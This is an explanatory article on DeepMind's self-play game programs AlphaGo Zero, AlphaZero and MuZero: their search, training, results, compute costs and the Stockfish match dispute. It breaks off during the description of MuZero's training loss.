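# AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero: DeepMind's self-play systems

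## How Go programs learned and searched before AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero are game-playing programs that DeepMind, Google's London-based AI company, published between 2017 and 2020. They learn mainly by self-play, generating their own training data by playing against themselves. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go without studying human games. AlphaZero used one algorithm for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. MuZero searched using a learned model of each game instead of the rules. Researchers have argued ever since about what these results imply for how fast AI in general can improve.

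Most of the techniques in the three programs predate them, and many come from earlier attempts to make computers play Go. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. A player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls the larger area at the end wins. Go is a perfect-information game, which means both players see the whole state, and it involves no chance. Every position therefore has a definite result under perfect play, and a computer could in principle find that result by following every line of play to the end.

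In practice, a program can't search every possible sequence of moves in chess or Go. A game that lasts d moves, with b legal moves per position, has roughly b^d possible sequences. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives about 35 moves per position and 80 moves per game for chess, and about 250 and 150 for Go. That is roughly 10^123 sequences for chess and 10^360 for Go.

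Go programmers also lacked a decent way to judge a position, which made the game hard even on a 9 × 9 board, where the tree is far smaller. Nobody can search chess exhaustively either, but chess programs look some moves ahead, stop, and score the position with a formula based largely on counting the pieces. Go has nothing so convenient to count, because the stones are all alike and a group's value depends on whether it will survive a fight that may take dozens of moves to settle.

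### Policy, value and policy iteration

A policy gives a probability for each possible move in a position. A value is an estimate of the expected result from a position. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, a value of 0.2 corresponds to a 60% chance of winning. Values depend on who is playing, so the same position can be a sure win between experts and even between beginners. The value of position s under policy p is therefore the average final result of games that start from s, with both sides choosing moves by p.

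Both quantities shrink the search. With a good policy, the program can ignore most of the 250 moves, and a good value estimate lets it look fewer moves ahead and use the estimate from there.

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for improving policies and values by trial and error. The learner acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. In Go the reward arrives only when the game ends, so the learner has to work out which of perhaps 150 moves contributed to the win or loss. Supervised learning instead uses labelled examples, such as a large set of Go positions, each paired with the move an expert chose there.

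The classic way to learn a good policy is policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. The program starts with any policy, even a random one, plays games with it, and records how well each position tends to turn out. It then changes the policy to choose, in every position, the move that leads to the next position with the highest value. The old values don't describe the improved policy, so the program repeats both steps. If the positions are few enough to list in a table, this process ends in perfect play.

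Go has far too many positions to list in a table, so a program has to use a function, usually a neural network, that generalises from the positions it has met to those it hasn't. With such a function, the program is no longer guaranteed to reach perfect play. Earlier literature had also suggested that self-play training might oscillate or make the program lose skills it had already acquired.

### Monte Carlo tree search

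Go programs improved sharply after 2006, when the French programmer Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). MCTS estimates the value of a position from simulated games, called rollouts, so it doesn't need a formula for evaluating positions. In each rollout, the program plays quickly from the position to the end of the game, choosing moves at random or by a crude policy, and records who won. One rollout is very weak evidence, but the average of thousands carries some information.

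MCTS uses these estimates to grow a tree of possible continuations from the current position, which is the root. It mostly explores moves that look promising. For each move in the tree, the version in AlphaGo, DeepMind's first Go program, stores how many times the search has tried the move, the average result of those tries, and the move's prior, which is the probability a neural network gives the move before any search. A simulation is a single pass from the root down to a new position and back, and it has four steps.

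The program begins with selection, moving down the tree from the root and choosing the move with the highest sum of average result and bonus at each position. The bonus is proportional to the move's prior divided by one plus the number of times the search has already tried it. Leaving out the constant, a move with a prior of 0.6 that has been tried nine times gets a bonus of 0.6/10, or 0.06, while an untried move with a prior of 0.2 gets 0.2. The search therefore soon tries the neglected move, but keeps returning to it only if its results are good enough. It chooses the opponent's replies by the same rule, with results evaluated from the opponent's point of view.

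When the walk reaches a position that isn't in the tree, the program expands the tree by adding that position, with a prior for each legal move. It then evaluates the position, which in older programs meant running a rollout. Finally, it backs the result up, adding one to the count of each move along the path and updating that move's average. The next simulation starts from the root with the updated counts and averages. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the root move that the search has tried most often.

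Given unlimited simulations, this procedure converges on perfect play. When a program has only a few seconds to search, the result depends heavily on the quality of the rollouts, and in Go rollouts often misjudge a position. The best MCTS programs before AlphaGo had reached strong amateur level.

### Self-play before AlphaGo

Programs have been learning from games against themselves since the 1950s. Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program in 1952 and had a learning version by 1955. It scored positions with a weighted sum of features and learned by changing the weights. In one set-up, two copies of the program played each other. One revised its weights after each move, while the other kept its weights fixed for the whole game. When the learning copy won, Samuel gave its weights to the other one. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel reported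 that after 8 or 10 hours of machine time the program could play better than the person who wrote it.

Samuel gave the program the rules, a list of features that might matter, and what he called "a sense of direction", a built-in preference for winning quickly and losing slowly. He gave the piece count a large fixed weight in place of an explicit reward for winning, hoping this would keep the program improving. Sometimes long runs of self-play made it worse until Samuel reset its largest weight to zero. A later version, which also learned from book games, was much stronger, but Samuel conceded in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) that it was "still unable to outplay checker masters".

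The great early success was in backgammon, where Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, from the early 1990s, used a neural network to estimate the chance of winning. It learned by temporal differences. After each move, it shifted its estimate for the previous position towards its estimate for the new one, so that information from the final result gradually spread backwards through the game. *Applications and Case Studies*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, describes its training. The network started with random weights, and its first games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves before one side won more or less by accident. After about 300,000 games, it played roughly as well as the best existing backgammon software, including Tesauro's own Neurogammon, which had learned from expert moves.

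TD-Gammon's first version had almost no backgammon knowledge, although Tesauro chose its 198 inputs to mark things players care about, such as a lone piece that the opponent can hit. He then added specialised features that experts had devised, kept the self-play, and got a clearly better program. Later versions, with larger networks and some lookahead, came close to the best human players. In backgammon, then, self-play could match human expertise, but combining the two worked better than self-play alone.

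Nobody managed the same in Go. NeuroGo learned by temporal differences to predict territory, using a network whose design reflected Go concepts such as which stones connect. Another program, RLGO, learned to predict the winner from a weighted sum over every possible 3 × 3 pattern of stones. Both reached only a weak amateur level, according to Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues' 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

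The same paper lists the human knowledge used in earlier self-play programs for other games. Programmers designed the input features by hand. Some also set the values of chess or checkers pieces, some restricted the moves a program could consider, and some used existing programs as training opponents. MCTS programs for Go also used handcrafted features, both for rollouts and for choosing moves inside the tree. Silver and colleagues note that all previous Go programs ruled out moves that fill in the player's own eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group alive. The rules allow these moves, though beginners are right to avoid them.

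### AlphaGo Fan, AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master

DeepMind's first published program, now known as AlphaGo Fan, combined MCTS with deep neural networks, and human games were its starting point. In the work they published in 2016, Silver and colleagues trained a policy network on 30 million positions from the KGS Go Server, a site for online play, to predict the move the human player had made. It was right 57.0% of the time on positions it hadn't seen, against 44.4% for the best earlier system. Handcrafted input features accounted for little of this, since a network with only the raw board and the move history still managed 55.7%. (Small gains in accuracy did produce large gains in playing strength, so the difference may have mattered more than it looks.)

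DeepMind then refined a copy of this network by self-play. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, and training made moves from won games more probable and moves from lost games less probable. The refined network beat the original in more than 80% of their games. Without search, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move.

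A separate value network learned to predict the winner. When trained on human games, it memorised how particular games had ended, because successive positions in a game differ by a single stone yet share the same result. Its squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The team therefore had the refined policy network play 30 million games against itself and took one position from each. Training on these positions gave errors of 0.226 on the training data and 0.234 on new data, so the network was memorising very little.

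During play, AlphaGo Fan evaluated each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout. The rollouts used a much cruder policy that needed 2 microseconds per move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network. The value network alone was enough to beat every other Go program, but the version that averaged both evaluations won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one.

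In these tests, the network trained only to imitate humans gave the search better priors than the stronger network refined by self-play. Silver and colleagues presumed that this was because humans choose a varied range of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. The value network, however, did better when trained on games played by the self-play network than on games played by the imitation network.

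In October 2015 AlphaGo Fan, running on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors (GPUs), beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. It was the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap. It also won a set of faster, informal games 3–2, according to a course page at the University of Alberta.

AlphaGo Lee was the version that beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016. It ran on 48 TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks. The networks were larger, but the more interesting change was that the value network now learned from fast games that the whole program, including its search, played against itself. DeepMind repeated this procedure several times. This was already close to policy iteration, because each round of games improved the value network, which made the program stronger for the next round.

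AlphaGo Master used the same network design, learning algorithm and tree search as AlphaGo Zero. But its training began with supervised learning from human games, and it kept AlphaGo Lee's handcrafted features and rollouts. Around New Year 2017, it played top professionals online and won all 60 games.

The strength of these programs can be compared on the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between two ratings. A player who is g points ahead wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−g/400)), so a 200-point lead means about a 75% chance of winning. In a tournament at five seconds per move, Silver and colleagues measured AlphaGo Fan at 3,144, AlphaGo Lee at 3,739 and AlphaGo Master at 4,858. By the formula, Lee should beat Fan about 97% of the time, and Master should almost never lose to Lee. The team included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in the calculation because ratings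 based only on games between related programs come out too high.

Master was more than 1,100 points stronger than AlphaGo Lee and ran on 4 TPUs instead of 48, but it still used human games, so its lead can't have come from giving them up. Its results left open whether those games still helped. There were reasons to think they did, since expert features had improved TD-Gammon, human priors had improved AlphaGo Fan's search, and self-play without human games had never taken a Go program past weak amateur level. Silver and colleagues argued, however, that expert data may limit how strong the systems that learn from it can become. In MCTS, for example, a move that humans rarely play starts with a low prior, so the search may hardly explore it. To find out whether human games were necessary or were holding the program back, DeepMind had to run much the same algorithm from random play, without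 human games, and the result was AlphaGo Zero.

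## AlphaGo Zero learns Go from self-play alone, 2017

DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero on 18 October 2017, and *Nature* published the paper by Silver and colleagues the next day. DeepMind describes the program as starting "tabula rasa" because it begins with random play and has the rules but no human games. A neural network guides a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. Training adjusts the network towards the search's choices, which improves the next searches. This is a form of policy iteration, with MCTS as the step that improves the policy.

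### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero replaced the separate policy and value networks of AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee with a single network, which takes a position s and outputs a pair (p, v). Here p is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each intersection and one for passing, and v is a number between −1 and 1 that estimates the result for the player about to move.

The network's input is a stack of 17 grids of ones and zeros, each 19 × 19. Eight grids mark the current player's stones in this position and the seven before it, eight do the same for the opponent, and the last shows which colour is to move. The network needs the history because the rules forbid repeating earlier positions. It needs the colour because White receives extra points for moving second (7.5 in DeepMind's matches).

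In self-play, the program runs 1,600 simulations before every move, which takes about 0.4 seconds. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network supplies both the priors and the value, without a rollout. *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang et al., 2018) describes how automatic tuning of the earlier programs kept shifting weight from rollouts to the value network, until the team dropped rollouts.

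The search turns its visit counts into a new set of move probabilities, π, and the program picks its move from them. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner, and each position gets a result, z, which is +1 if the winner was to move and −1 otherwise. The program stores each position, s, with its π and z. Training then moves the network's move probabilities, p, towards π and its predicted result, v, towards z.

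This arrangement eases the problem of working out which of perhaps 150 moves decided a game, because the search gives each position its own π. The value estimate still has to learn from one win or loss per game. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), which introduced the open-source program KataGo, describes this as a serious shortage of data.

At the start of training, p and v are arbitrary, so the search has almost no useful information except in the last few moves of a game, where simulations reach finished positions and the rules give the true result. In *ELF OpenGo*, a reimplementation by Facebook's AI researchers, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) tested whether knowledge spreads backwards from there, as one would expect, and found only a weak version of this pattern. Opening moves lagged somewhat, but the middle game and the endgame improved at almost the same rate.

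### The selection rule and the loss

AlphaGo Zero chooses moves inside the tree in almost the same way as AlphaGo Fan. Written out in full, with N for a move's visits, Q for its mean value and P for its prior, the rule is to follow the move with the highest score, where

score = Q + c·P·√(total visits)/(1 + N)

and "total visits" is the sum of N over all moves in that position. The square root makes a move's bonus grow slowly while the search tries its rivals, so even a move with poor early results eventually gets another look. Wu points out that if every move had the same value, the visits would end up roughly proportional to the priors. The search therefore changes the network's policy mainly where it finds that some moves are better than others.

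The constant c controls how much the search explores. If c is too small, the search keeps returning to moves that already look good, and if it is too large, the search spreads its simulations over too many moves to look far ahead. DeepMind's paper doesn't give the value. Tian and colleagues tried 0.5, 1.5 and 5 and got the best results with 1.5. KataGo uses 1.1.

Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from their targets:

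loss = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the value. In the second, π·log p is the sum, over all moves, of each move's π times the logarithm of its p. With the minus sign, this term is smallest when p equals π. The last term penalizes large weights by adding up the squares of the network's weights, θ, which helps prevent overfitting. Its constant c, which is different from the one in the selection rule, was set to 0.0001 by DeepMind.

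Suppose a position has three legal moves, the search has made 16 visits, and c in the selection rule is 1. The square root of 16 is 4, which gives the following scores.

| Move | Visits N | Mean value Q | Prior P | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 × 4/13 = 0.185 | 0.385 |
| B | 3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.25 × 4/4 = 0.250 | 0.400 |
| C | 1 | −0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 × 4/2 = 0.300 | 0.200 |

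The search tries B next, although A has the higher mean value. C has the largest bonus, but its one bad result outweighs that bonus. If the search stopped after this simulation, the visit counts would be 12, 4 and 1, and dividing each by the total of 17 would give π = 0.71, 0.24 and 0.06.

Suppose the network gave this position v = 0.2 and the player to move went on to win. The value term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. With the priors as p, the policy term is 0.80, so the loss before regularisation (the penalty on large weights) is 1.44. Training on this position would raise A's probability from 0.60 towards 0.71, cut C's from 0.15 towards 0.06 and leave B's almost unchanged. It would also raise v towards 1, while training on a similar position that ended in defeat would lower v towards −1. If the player wins 60% of such games, these effects balance at v = 0.2.

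### Exploration and the 55% test

A program that always plays the move it currently rates highest may never discover that another is better. AlphaGo Zero therefore adds randomness to self-play in two places.

The program chooses each move with probability π, which is proportional to N^(1/τ), where N is the move's visit count and τ is called the temperature. For the first 30 moves of a game, τ is 1, so in the example above the program would play A 71% of the time and B 24%. After that τ is close to zero, and the program always plays the most visited move. Tian and colleagues found the paper ambiguous about whether the training targets also put all their probability on the most visited move after move 30. They kept their targets proportional to the visit counts throughout.

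The program also adds randomness to the priors at the root. It replaces each prior with 75% of the network's probability plus 25% of a random number drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.03. On an empty board, this distribution usually puts most of its weight on a dozen or so moves. If a move with a probability of 0.001 gets a random number of 0.1, its prior becomes about 0.026, high enough for the search to try it several times. If the results are bad, the search goes back to other moves.

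This doesn't always lead the search to a good move. In informal tests, Wu saw the search drop some good moves favoured by the noise too early because they looked bad at first. Most moves favoured by the noise are bad, and their extra visits also end up in π, so the network learns to give them some probability. KataGo forces a minimum number of visits to such moves and then removes the surplus from the training target.

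DeepMind used only the best network so far to generate training games. After every 1,000 training steps, the current network played 400 games against the best one, with random move selection turned off. The current network replaced the best one only if it won more than 55% of these games. A network of equal strength would pass this test by luck about 2% of the time, and a true 55% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 35 Elo points. Samuel's checkers program used a cruder version of the same idea in the 1950s.

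### The three-day and 40-day runs

The first full run lasted about three days and used a residual network of 20 blocks. Each block is a small group of layers whose output is added to its input, so the block only has to learn a correction. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself, and the team updated the network 700,000 times, each time using 2,048 positions from the most recent 500,000 games.

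AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for several months, after 36 hours of training. After 72 hours, Silver and colleagues matched it against the exact version that had beaten Lee Sedol, under the time limits used in Seoul, and AlphaGo Zero won 100–0.

DeepMind's team reports smooth progress throughout training, without the oscillation or forgetting that earlier work had led people to expect. The strength of Tian and colleagues' program, by contrast, varied a good deal during training, even when they made smaller updates to the network. They also warn that ratings based only on games between successive versions can hide drops in strength, since each version only has to beat the one before it. This should be less of a problem for DeepMind's ratings, because the team also tested AlphaGo Zero against older programs with fixed ratings.

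For the second run, the team doubled the network to 40 blocks and trained from scratch again, for about 40 days and 29 million games. The program beat AlphaGo Master 89–11, with two hours per player. In the tournament at five seconds per move, it reached an Elo rating of 5,185, against 4,858 for Master and 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee. Under the Elo formula, a 327-point lead corresponds to winning about 87% of games, close to the match result.

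The team also entered the network without search, so that it played its most probable move. It scored 3,055, slightly below AlphaGo Fan, which searched on many machines. Search therefore added more than 2,100 points, even though the network had trained for 40 days to reproduce the search's choices.

### What self-play and the new network each contributed

To compare self-play with learning from people, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same 20-block design on human games from the KGS server and gave it the same kind of search. This player was stronger at first, but the self-play version beat it within 24 hours of training. The network trained on human games was still better at predicting professionals' moves, getting 54.3% right on a separate set of professional games, against 49.0% for the self-play network after three days. It was worse at predicting the winners of those games,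 with a squared error of 0.207 against 0.177.

In the ELF OpenGo run, agreement with professional moves levelled off at about 46% early in training, while the program kept getting stronger. After that point, playing better evidently no longer meant playing more like a professional.

The comparison is between self-play and pure imitation, but AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee had combined the two. Comparing AlphaGo Zero with AlphaGo Master is a better test of whether human games help a program that also learns by self-play, but Master also used handcrafted features and rollouts, which Zero did not. The experiments show that a program can reach superhuman strength at Go without human games. They don't show whether human games made Master weaker, or by how much.

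Some of AlphaGo Zero's advantage over AlphaGo Lee also came from its network design. The team trained four networks on the same 2 million self-play games. Two used AlphaGo Lee's convolutional design and two used the residual design, and the team tested each design with separate and combined policy and value networks. The residual design added over 600 Elo points, and combining the networks added about another 600. The combined network was slightly worse at predicting moves but better at predicting results. It also saved computation, though Silver and colleagues think the greater benefit came from making one network learn features useful for both tasks.

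Together these gains come to about 1,200 points, while AlphaGo Zero's lead over AlphaGo Lee is 1,446. The two figures come from different sets of games, so one can't simply subtract them, but the network design clearly accounts for a large part of the improvement. This conflicts somewhat with the announcement of the system. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) lists the single network among several helpful differences and adds that "it is the algorithmic change that makes the system much more powerful".

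### What AlphaGo Zero discovered, and when

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero played much like a human beginner, capturing stones whenever it could. By 19 hours, its games showed the basics of surrounding territory and keeping groups alive. It rediscovered several joseki, the standard corner sequences that professionals learn, and later preferred previously unknown variations.

AlphaGo Zero learned ladders surprisingly late in its training, though people learn them almost at once. In a ladder, one player keeps threatening to capture a group while the other keeps extending it to escape, creating a zigzag of stones across the board. The outcome often depends on a stone at the far end. A beginner can trace the zigzag with a finger to see where it leads.

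ELF OpenGo never fully mastered ladders. Tian and colleagues tested it on 100 ladder positions and found that it still made mistakes late in training, even with 6,400 simulations per move instead of 1,600. They suspect that convolutional networks, which combine information from small patches of the board, are poorly suited to ladders and memorise particular ones instead of learning the general rule.

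### Hardware for playing and for training

AlphaGo Zero played its matches on a single machine with 4 TPUs, but training it took far more hardware. DeepMind used 64 GPUs and 19 CPU servers to update the network, and probably much more to generate the self-play games. DeepMind's paper doesn't give the number of machines used for self-play.

*How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?*, an outside estimate, calculates the cost of the three-day run from the number of games. At an average of 211 moves per game and 0.4 seconds per move, 4.9 million games take about 414 million seconds of machine time. Finishing in three days would take about 1,595 machines, or 6,380 TPUs if each machine had four, which would cost about $3 million to rent. The number of TPUs is uncertain because the AlphaGo Zero paper doesn't describe the self-play machines. The 40-day run must have cost several times as much, because it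 used about six times as many games and a network twice as deep.

AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends* estimates that AlphaGo Zero's computation cost roughly $10 million, including preliminary experiments. The estimate draws partly on a remark by Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, that the training hardware cost up to $35 million, although other projects used it too. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates that training took about 300,000 times as much computation as AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network from 2012 that trained on two GPUs in under a week.

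### The knowledge DeepMind supplied

Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of Go that they built into the program, which is also what someone would have to replace to apply the method to another game:

- The rules. The search uses them to find the legal moves, to work out the position after each move, and to score finished games. A game ends when both players pass or after 722 moves.
- A scoring method, called Tromp–Taylor, that works for any final position. The scoring rules people use aren't well defined if a game stops before the players have settled the borders of their territory.
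- The shape of the board. The input is a 19 × 19 image, and the network's design suits a grid.
- The symmetries of Go. Rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game, so the program uses all eight versions of a position in training and picks one at random when it evaluates a position during search. Apart from White's extra points, swapping the colours makes no difference either, so the network always views the board from the side of the player to move.

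Unlike earlier programs, AlphaGo Zero may even fill in its own eyes.

The list leaves out the design of the learning system itself. The network's architecture came from research on image recognition, and the team automatically tuned the search settings using a network from a preliminary run. Before the 40-day run, they tuned the settings again using the network from the three-day run. Nobody intervened during training, but each run benefited from earlier ones. Such tuning can matter a lot. Chen and colleagues gained 94 and 103 Elo points for AlphaGo by adjusting its search settings in two rounds before the match with Lee Sedol. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus later objected to the phrase "tabula rasa", partly because the search procedure was built in.

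AlphaGo Zero also learned more slowly than it had to because it did without more specific knowledge of Go. KataGo, which likewise starts from random play and uses no human games, overtook ELF OpenGo with about one-fiftieth of the computation. Much of the saving came from general improvements to training, but some came from knowledge of Go. For example, KataGo's network receives extra inputs about the position and learns to predict who will own each point at the end of the game. If KataGo loses because it misjudged one corner, the error in that corner's predicted ownership locates the mistake, which the result alone can't do.

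## AlphaZero and MuZero extend the method to other games and unknown rules, 2017–2020

AlphaGo Zero relied on several features of Go, including the symmetry of the board and the absence of draws. In December 2017, seven weeks after announcing AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind released a preprint on AlphaZero, which did not rely on these features and learned chess and shogi as well as Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the full results, with new matches, in *Science* a year later as *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*.

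### Adapting the method to chess and shogi

DeepMind kept AlphaGo Zero's convolutional design for AlphaZero, although it suits chess and shogi less well than Go. A convolutional network detects the same small patterns across the board, which fits Go because the rules are the same at every point and stones affect each other through their neighbours. In chess, a pawn can advance two squares only from its starting row, and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. Shogi has a larger board and more kinds of pieces than chess, and players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own.

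AlphaZero also keeps AlphaGo Zero's loss and its basic search, but a game can now end in a draw, which counts as 0. The value therefore estimates the expected result instead of the chance of winning. A position that leads to 30% wins, 60% draws and 10% losses has a value of 0.2, the same as one that leads to 60% wins and 40% losses.

AlphaZero no longer rotates or reflects positions, because pawns only move forward and castling differs between the two sides of the board. In Go, this means giving up seven extra copies of every training position. AlphaZero also drops the 55% test. It continually trains a single network and always uses the latest version to generate self-play games.

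DeepMind used the same settings for all three games, with two exceptions. It changed the schedule for the learning rate, which controls the size of each training update, and it scaled the random noise at the root of the search tree to the typical number of legal moves in each game. The team trained a separate network for each game, so what AlphaZero learned from chess did not carry over to shogi.

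In the 2017 preprint *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues list the game knowledge they still gave AlphaZero. As in AlphaGo Zero, the search uses the full rules, and the team also used the rules to design the network's inputs and outputs. In chess, the inputs include castling rights, repeated positions and the number of moves without progress, none of which a player can see from the pieces alone. The output covers 4,672 possible moves, or 73 ways of moving from each of the 64 squares, and the program sets the probability of illegal moves to zero. A simple list of moves worked almost as well, though training was slightly slower.

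### Training and results

During training, 5,000 TPUs generated self-play games and 16 newer ones updated the network. Each game took 700,000 training steps of 4,096 positions. The final matches, at three hours per player plus 15 seconds per move, gave these results:

| Game | Training time | Opponent | AlphaZero's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 9 hours | Stockfish, 2016 computer champion | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
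| Shogi | about 12 hours | Elmo, 2017 computer champion | won 91.2% of games |
| Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero, three-day version | won 61% of games |

In fast test games, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, a widely reported figure. The training used 5,000 TPUs, so those four hours amount to 20,000 TPU-hours, or more than two years on a single chip.

Silver and colleagues take the Go result as evidence that the general method can make up for not using the board's symmetry. AlphaZero and AlphaGo Zero had both trained for 700,000 steps, but each AlphaZero step used twice as many positions. AlphaZero didn't play the much stronger 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero in the match.

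AlphaZero discovered the most common human chess openings during self-play and used them often. In several games against Stockfish, it gave up pieces for an advantage that appeared only much later. Its play was stranger in shogi, where it moved its king to the centre of the board. Yoshiharu Habu, one of the game's greatest players, told DeepMind that this goes against shogi theory and looks perilous, but that AlphaZero stayed in control (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018, *AlphaZero*).

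### Searching a thousand times fewer positions

AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second in chess, while Stockfish examined about 60 million. Stockfish at the time scored positions with a weighted sum of handcrafted features, such as piece values, pawn structure and king safety. It used alpha–beta search, which assumes that each side will choose the move with the best score for itself and skips any line that provably can't affect the decision. Each of AlphaZero's evaluations took far longer, but its network directed the search towards a few promising moves.

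Silver and colleagues also suggested in the preprint that MCTS might have worked well with a neural network because it is less affected by the network's errors. A network's evaluations can occasionally be badly wrong. Alpha–beta search passes a single score up from the end of the best line it finds, so one badly misjudged position can determine the move. MCTS averages the values of many positions, so errors in different directions tend to cancel out.

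AlphaZero still beat Stockfish with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. It won 46% of its games against Elmo with a hundredth of Elmo's time. Stockfish began to outscore AlphaZero only when it had 30 times as long to think, according to Pete's Chess.com report *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (2018).

### The dispute over the Stockfish match

The 2017 preprint reported a shorter match, in which AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Chess programmers and some grandmasters thought the conditions were unfair. Doggers's *AlphaZero Chess* includes a detailed reply from Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors.

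Romstad objected mainly to giving both programs a fixed one minute per move. Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into making it recognise critical positions and spend more time on them, which was useless under a fixed time. The version in the match was also a year old. It ran 64 search threads, far more than its developers had properly tested, but had only 1 gigabyte of hash memory, which stores positions already analysed. Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions. He also called the match a comparison of "apples to orangutans" because the two programs ran on such different hardware.

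AlphaZero played the match against Stockfish on one machine with four TPUs. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura complained that it was using a Google supercomputer while Stockfish ran on something like a laptop, but the supercomputer description was roughly true only of AlphaZero's training.

For the *Science* paper, DeepMind replaced the fixed minute per move with three hours per player plus 15 seconds a move, so Stockfish could manage its own time. AlphaZero spent a twentieth of its remaining time on each move. Stockfish had the settings from its 2016 championship final. Chess Programming Wiki's *AlphaZero* lists these as 44 threads on 44 processor cores, 32 gigabytes of hash memory and tables of perfect play for endgames with up to six pieces.

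DeepMind also ran matches against a development version of Stockfish from January 2018, and against a variant with a strong opening book, a store of prepared opening moves. Other matches began from common human openings or from the positions used in the 2016 championship. AlphaZero won every match. The opening book helped Stockfish win more games, but AlphaZero also lost some games because it chose its opening moves with some randomness to avoid repeating games.

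Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72% to 84% of games. With draws counted as half a point, AlphaZero's score against Stockfish fell from 64% to 57.5%, which reduces its lead under the Elo formula from about 100 points to about 52. Longer thinking times may explain part of the change. Even so, the original conditions probably exaggerated AlphaZero's advantage, though they didn't create it.

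No match could settle the hardware question, because Stockfish couldn't use TPUs and AlphaZero was designed for them. Silver and colleagues say one of these TPUs runs a network about as fast as a Titan V, a high-end graphics card. ChessBase, a chess news site, said that card's performance was close to that of a $1,200 consumer model. AlphaZero used four TPUs and 44 processor cores, so it probably had more computing power than Stockfish. But it also won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, which suggests that the extra power doesn't fully explain its success.

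Stockfish has since adopted neural networks while keeping alpha–beta search, so a program doesn't have to average its evaluations to use a network well. According to its release notes, Stockfish 16.1 removed the handcrafted evaluation altogether in 2024. Computer Chess Index (2026), an unofficial rating list, rates Stockfish 18 about 268 points above Stockfish 9 from 2018, and Stockfish's developers report that version 19 gains up to 44 more. The current version would very probably beat the 2018 AlphaZero.

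### How MuZero plans without a simulator

AlphaZero can look ahead only because the rules of the game give it a perfect simulator. Programs for robotics or industrial control usually don't have a simulator that reliable.

One alternative is to learn a model of the environment and search with that. Earlier programs of this kind often tried to predict every pixel of future images, which takes a lot of computation, much of it spent on irrelevant details. They did worse on Atari video games than model-free programs, which learn what to do without predicting what will happen next. But model-free programs were weak at games that require precise lookahead, such as chess and Go.

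Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced MuZero, which learns to predict only what its search needs. It consists of three functions, all neural networks:

- The representation function, h, turns recent observations, such as board positions or screen images, into a grid of numbers called the hidden state, s⁰.
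- The dynamics function, g, takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state: (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
- The prediction function, f, takes a hidden state and gives a policy and a value, like AlphaZero's network: (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ).

Suppose MuZero is evaluating a move in Go and the opponent's reply. It uses h to encode the actual board as s⁰, applies g to s⁰ and the move to get s¹, and applies g again to s¹ and the reply to get s². It then uses f to estimate the value of s². The program never constructs a board with the two new stones on it. Otherwise the search works much like AlphaZero's, and each simulation calls g and f at most once.

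MuZero also had to handle the wide range of Atari scores. The selection rule adds a move's mean value to an exploration bonus, which works poorly when one game gives a few points and another gives hundreds of thousands. MuZero therefore rescales values to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values found so far in the search tree. If they range from 200 to 600, a value of 500 becomes 0.75.

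### Training over five imagined steps

To train the model, MuZero picks a position from a stored game and encodes it with h. It then applies g five times, using the five actions that the program actually took next. The model has to imagine the consequences, but the stored game shows what really happened, so training can compare the two at every step. The loss is

loss = Σₖ [Lᵣ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + Lᵥ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + Lₚ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ)] + c‖θ‖²

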